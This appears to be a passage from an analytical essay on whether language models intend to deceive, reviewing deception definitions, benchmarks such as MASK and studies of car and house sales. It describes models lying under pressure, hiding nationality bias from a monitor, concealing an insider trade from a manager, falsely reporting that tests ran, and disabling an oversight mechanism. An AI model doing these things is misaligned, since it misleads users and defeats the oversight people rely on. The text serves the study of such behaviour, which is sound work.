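Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar case, in which a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog whines to get the door open, and presumably wouldn't if the door were already open. The owner falsely believes that the dog needs the toilet, and the dog doesn't share that belief. So the dog seems to meet Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, although it may only have learned that whining opens doors.

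Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, adapt a scheme that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson devised for animals in 1986. *Passive* deception is something the deceiver can't switch off, such as a stick insect's body. *Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but only as a reflex or a learned habit, as when an opossum plays dead. *Tactical* deception is something an agent does because of its effect on another's state of mind, as when a poker player bluffs. One could test which kind the dog is capable of by seeing what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it just keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit.

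Suppose C also has a sceptical buyer, Dev, who says he has seen a police photograph of the crash. Repeating "This car has had no accidents" won't convince him. A salesman trying to control what Dev believed would try something else, such as suggesting that the photograph showed a different car.

Training can produce behaviour that is hard to classify as either deliberate deception or reflex. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which then decided who got a loan. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities.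 Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further work.

### Generalised beliefs and desires

Thormann also thinks that definitions based on behaviour count too many things as deception, though he criticises Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung rather than Ward and colleagues. For Tarsney, an AI system's statement is deceptive if it tends to move hearers' beliefs further from those they would hold if they had all the relevant information and time to think. Thormann's counterexample is Mary, who thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date, when it is actually Monday. John laughs at her for this, so she shows him the phone and convinces him. She has moved him away from the truth, and this served her purpose, since she hates it when he belittles her, but she has only made a mistake.

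Thormann admits that neither Tarsney nor Dung offered a complete definition of deception. Ward and colleagues' definition handles Mary correctly, since she believes it is Tuesday. But it doesn't exclude the dog, though Thormann's alternative probably does.

He replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states that don't require a mind, which he calls *g-beliefs* and *g-desires* (the "g" is for "generalised"). Their joint function is to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A table has no such states, because it can't behave differently. A thermostat has them, because it combines a temperature reading with a target that somebody can change.

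On Thormann's definition, a system *E* strategically deceives *A* about a false proposition *p* if and only if

- *E*'s behaviour makes *A* g-believe *p*, or stops *A* from coming to g-believe that *p* is false;
- *E* g-believes that *p* is false; and
- *E* behaves this way because it g-desires that *A* be misled in this way and g-believes that the behaviour will achieve it.

The last condition requires states about somebody else's beliefs. A thermostat has none, so it can't deceive anyone. Neither can Program B, which has one rule and no separate states for what has happened to the car and for its goal. The dog can deceive its owner only if it keeps track of what he thinks.

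Program C would need one state that tracks whether the buyer believes the crash happened and another that steers her away from believing it. Thormann cites work by Wentao Zhu and colleagues, who trained probes on a model's activations to identify what the characters in a story believed. He suggests checking a model's activations at the end of a deceptive answer for a representation of the hearer acquiring a false belief. Researchers could then interfere with this representation. If C could still discuss cars but not mislead buyers, the representation probably helped produce the deception. Thormann doesn't think the existing experiments establish that language models have states with this role.

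His definition is closer to the traditional one than Ward and colleagues' is, because it restores the second-order aim. But a g-desire is still not a full intention. Thormann concedes that people might meet his conditions unintentionally. A nervous host, guided by what his guests will think, might say that everything is fine whenever they look worried, without deciding to mislead them. So finding g-desires in C wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that intending something means committing to a plan. They would want to know whether C settled on hiding the crash and organised the rest of the conversation around it.

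### Lying under pressure

Most experiments on language models examine the models' output rather than their internal processes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 1,500 situations designed to elicit false statements. Each situation concerns a claim the researchers know to be true or false, such as that 11.4 per cent of people in the United States were poor in 2020.

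1. The researchers put the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with some other goal. It might have to write a press statement for somebody who would look better if poverty were lower. They call what it claims about the proposition its statement, *S*.
2. They ask the same model about the proposition three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as its belief, *B*. If not, the model has no belief on the matter.
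3. They count the statement as a lie if *S* ≠ *B*. Separately, they count the belief as inaccurate if *B* differs from the truth.

This separates dishonesty from error. A model that says 9 per cent both when asked neutrally and in the press statement is wrong but honest, while one that gives the correct figure of 11.4 per cent when asked neutrally but says 4 per cent in the press statement is dishonest. A language model extracts *S* and *B* from the replies, and the automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own on 86.4 per cent of 150 hand-labelled examples.

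Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the situations, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Developers have since replaced all these models. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (the rank correlation was 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so ignorance can't explain the larger models' falsehoods. The headline score is generous because it counts evasive answers as honest. None of the leading models openly told the truth in more than 46 per cent of cases.

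Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver believe it. They measure whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. They explain that the intent is "built into the fabric of the examples", and that they don't check for it.

The falsehood disappears when the incentive is removed, which is some evidence about intention because it resembles Ward and colleagues' test. But the pressure prompt changes other things too. It often gives the model a job and a text to write, and a model that writes a false press statement may be more like a ghostwriter who gives clients what they ask for. In that case, somebody intends to mislead the public, but it might be the client rather than the model.

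Ren and colleagues also tried to take GPT-4o out of its role and then asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases, which supports their claim that the model could recognise its falsehoods. Smith and colleagues point out that confessing readily is also a sign that the deception wasn't very strategic. That may be right, but somebody can try to deceive and be bad at it. Most of the two- and three-year-olds who lied about peeking at a toy then blurted out what it was.

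### Misleading a buyer over a whole conversation

A single answer reveals little about what a speaker is trying to do, so it makes sense to look at longer conversations. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had one model try to persuade another to come and see a house. The seller knew the truth about five features of the house, and the researchers measured how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs from that truth. They call this *belief misalignment*:

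(‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

Here φ lists the facts, with 1 for each feature the house has and 0 for each it lacks. The buyer's probabilities are *b*₀ at the start and *b*ₙ after the seller has spoken *n* times, and the bars mean that we add up the differences. Suppose the house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially gives "large" and "has a garage" a probability of 0.5 each, so her total error is 1. The seller speaks twice, calls the house "quite spacious" and never mentions a garage. If she now gives "large" a probability of 0.9 and leaves "has a garage" at 0.5, her error is 1.4, and the misalignment is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

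The researchers asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations from this task and three others. Belief misalignment agreed with their ratings better than any other measure the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.79. The models behaved deceptively in about 26 per cent of their turns without being told to deceive. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 0.67. Both are older models. The researchers suggest that the lower-scoring version may have been less able to engage with the strategic side of selling.

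Belief misalignment measures the buyer's beliefs, not the seller's aims, so an honest seller who had misread the plans could get the same score. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the deception as goal-directed because it was often greater where it helped with the task. This is some evidence of intent, since the sellers had been told the facts. But sounding enthusiastic also helps to sell houses, and the buyer's false beliefs might have been a side effect of that. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same seller a buyer who had already agreed to come to the showing. If the seller still exaggerated, the exaggerations probably weren't intended to get her to come.

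Another difficulty is that the buyers were language models. Anyone who thinks such models have no beliefs should conclude that no deception occurred in these conversations.

### When a developer says that its model deceived someone

Developers sometimes report deception by their own models. Ren and colleagues cite a well-known example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model pretended to have poor eyesight so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep software out.

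Saying that a model "deceived" someone may mean only that it said something false when it had the correct information. For example, a coding model might report that it ran all the tests when the log shows that it ran none. That might be an attempt to mislead the user, or it might be a habit of ending every job with a positive summary. "Deceived" may also mean that the model changed its story depending on who could check it, which would be much better evidence of an intention to deceive.

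Developers and researchers often rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an illegal tip and then had to report to its manager. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) quote its reasoning in *Lessons from a Chimp*: "I can't admit to acting on insider information". Few people would doubt that a human trader meant to deceive if he had written that in his diary. Smith and colleagues think such a clear statement generally settles how to label the behavior of today's models, though later models may deceive without writing down their reasons.

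Summerfield and colleagues note disagreement over whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reaches its answer. In one study, researchers gave models hints about the answers to exam questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. This shows that the reasoning leaves things out, but not that it invents aims the model doesn't have. The finding is therefore a better reason to distrust innocent-looking reasoning than to disbelieve a written plan to deceive.

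A developer's report is therefore more informative if it describes the model's instructions, what the model knew, and what it did when deceiving would have been pointless. Without these details, "deceived" may mean only that the model said something false.

### Playing a deceiver

Even a written plan to deceive could be part of a performance. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that chatbots are best understood as playing roles "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. In their account, a chatbot can still say something false "in good faith" if it is playing an honest character but has the wrong information, or "deliberately" if it is playing a deceptive one. On this view, the intention to deceive Anna belongs to a crooked salesman whom C is playing.

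Smith and colleagues found some evidence of role-play in the tests themselves. One MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the way it locked eyes with him. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a thriller, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. When the researchers asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, most rated them much less plausible than genuine ones. Gemini often named an AI safety researcher when asked who had probably written them, though the researchers acknowledge that asking may have prompted the suspicion.

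Playing a role doesn't rule out an intention to deceive, however. An undercover detective playing a drug buyer wants the dealers to believe her. An actor might give an identical performance, but she expects her audience to know that she is acting. So it matters what C takes its situation to be. If C treats the conversation as a story about a car salesman, it has misunderstood its job, but it isn't trying to deceive Anna. If it treats her as a customer who will rely on its answer, calling its behaviour role-play doesn't make it any less of an attempt to deceive her.

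### Reading too much into the words

Perhaps C has no intentions, and people read them into its text. *AI deception?*, a June 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objects to a news story that said AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". The post points out that programmers have been writing software to play bluffing games like poker and bridge for decades, but nobody talked about those programs that way.

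This comparison is also a problem for Ward and colleagues. Their war game is essentially a bluff, so a simple poker program might well meet their definition. Either such programs have been deceiving people all along, or the definition is too broad. Language Log adds that the way people talk about current AI isn't necessarily wrong. One reader replied that people do say a chess computer "wants" to get its queen out early, and that on Dennett's view this can be literally true.

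Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have invented a phrase, or she may just have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and analysed the results. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of demands for an orange.

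Summerfield and colleagues think that some research on AI models has similar faults. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then gave it the chance to disable a mechanism for overseeing it. If the model disables the mechanism, the researchers may have prompted it to do so, much as Nim's trainers prompted him. Summerfield and colleagues want experimenters to rely less on anecdotes, add control conditions, and say in advance what a more ordinary explanation would predict. They want better methods because they take seriously the risk that models may scheme.

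Their criticism counts against particular experiments more than against the idea that machines have intentions. Terrace's results suggested that Nim wasn't producing sentences, but Nim surely wanted the orange. Control conditions can also provide evidence for an intention. Suppose C denies the crash to Anna and admits it to Bruno, and nobody has told it to treat them differently. That difference doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the replies, so it would still need explaining. One explanation is that C wants to sell Anna the car.

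### Does the context change the belief?

Smith and colleagues raise another objection, that a prompt may change what a model believes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which one might call a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations. But they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim without strong evidence or something close to a trick. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it was being honest.

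The MASK prompts seem to work differently. When the researchers followed them with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. So some prompts seem to change a model's beliefs, while others only get it to play a role.

The MASK procedure finds a model's belief in one conversation and compares it with a statement from another, which is a problem if the prompt in the second conversation changes the belief. To avoid this, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claimed to present new evidence. But telling Gemini that it is Qwen seems to have changed what Gemini believed, even though it isn't much like presenting a well-researched thesis.

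C might come to believe its own denial in this way. If the dealer writes in C's instructions that he sells only cars with clean histories, C may conclude that the crash record belongs to a different car. It would then be sincere when it tells Anna that there were no accidents, even though it describes the crash to an insurer in another conversation.

Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of deception is someone acting against what they say. This evidence is hard to get from a model that only talks, because everything it does is another statement. So suppose C can also set prices and book inspections. If it tells Anna that the car has never crashed, but in the same conversation sets its minimum price to that of a repaired wreck, it hasn't come to believe its denial.

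Actions can be ambiguous too, because we need some idea of what somebody wants to work out what they believe from what they do. We can usually assume that animals want food, safety or a mate, but nobody has a comparable list for language models. If C books Anna's inspection at a garage that never looks at frames, it may know about the crash and want to hide it, or it may want a cheap inspection.

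### Telling a role from an intention

Since no single observation is decisive, it helps to compare what different explanations of C's denial predict.

| What happens | C has a habit of denying crashes | C is playing a salesman in a story | C is trying to deceive the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno will buy the car whatever its history | It still denies the crash | It does whatever suits the character | It has less reason to deny it |
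| Dev has seen a photograph of the crash | It repeats the denial | It may write a dramatic scene | It tries to explain the photograph away |
| Anna tells C that it can stop role-playing | It still denies the crash | It drops the part and tells her | It keeps up the denial |
| The dealer asks privately what C told Anna | It may deny the crash to him too | It says that it was playing a part | It can admit the lie, because he knows about the crash |
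| C can choose who inspects the car | Its choice has nothing to do with the crash | It may not treat the booking as real | It picks a garage that won't find the damage |

Anna's request to stop role-playing is probably the most useful of these, especially when paired with the dealer's question. A model that confesses to anyone who asks is making little effort to hide the truth. If it confesses to the dealer but not to Anna, it is hiding the truth from the person whose false belief leads to the sale.

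C could still produce everything in the last column by playing a deceptive salesman extremely well. It would have to stay in character with real customers, adapt to what each of them knew, and make real bookings that kept the damage hidden. Saying that C was only playing a part would then add no predictions to those we could make by saying that it intended to deceive. Ward and colleagues' definition would count this as intending to deceive, and Thormann's might, if the right states produced the behaviour. Someone who thinks that intentions must be conscious aims could still deny that C had one, but she would have to say the same about a human salesman who behaved the same way if she learned that he wasn't conscious.
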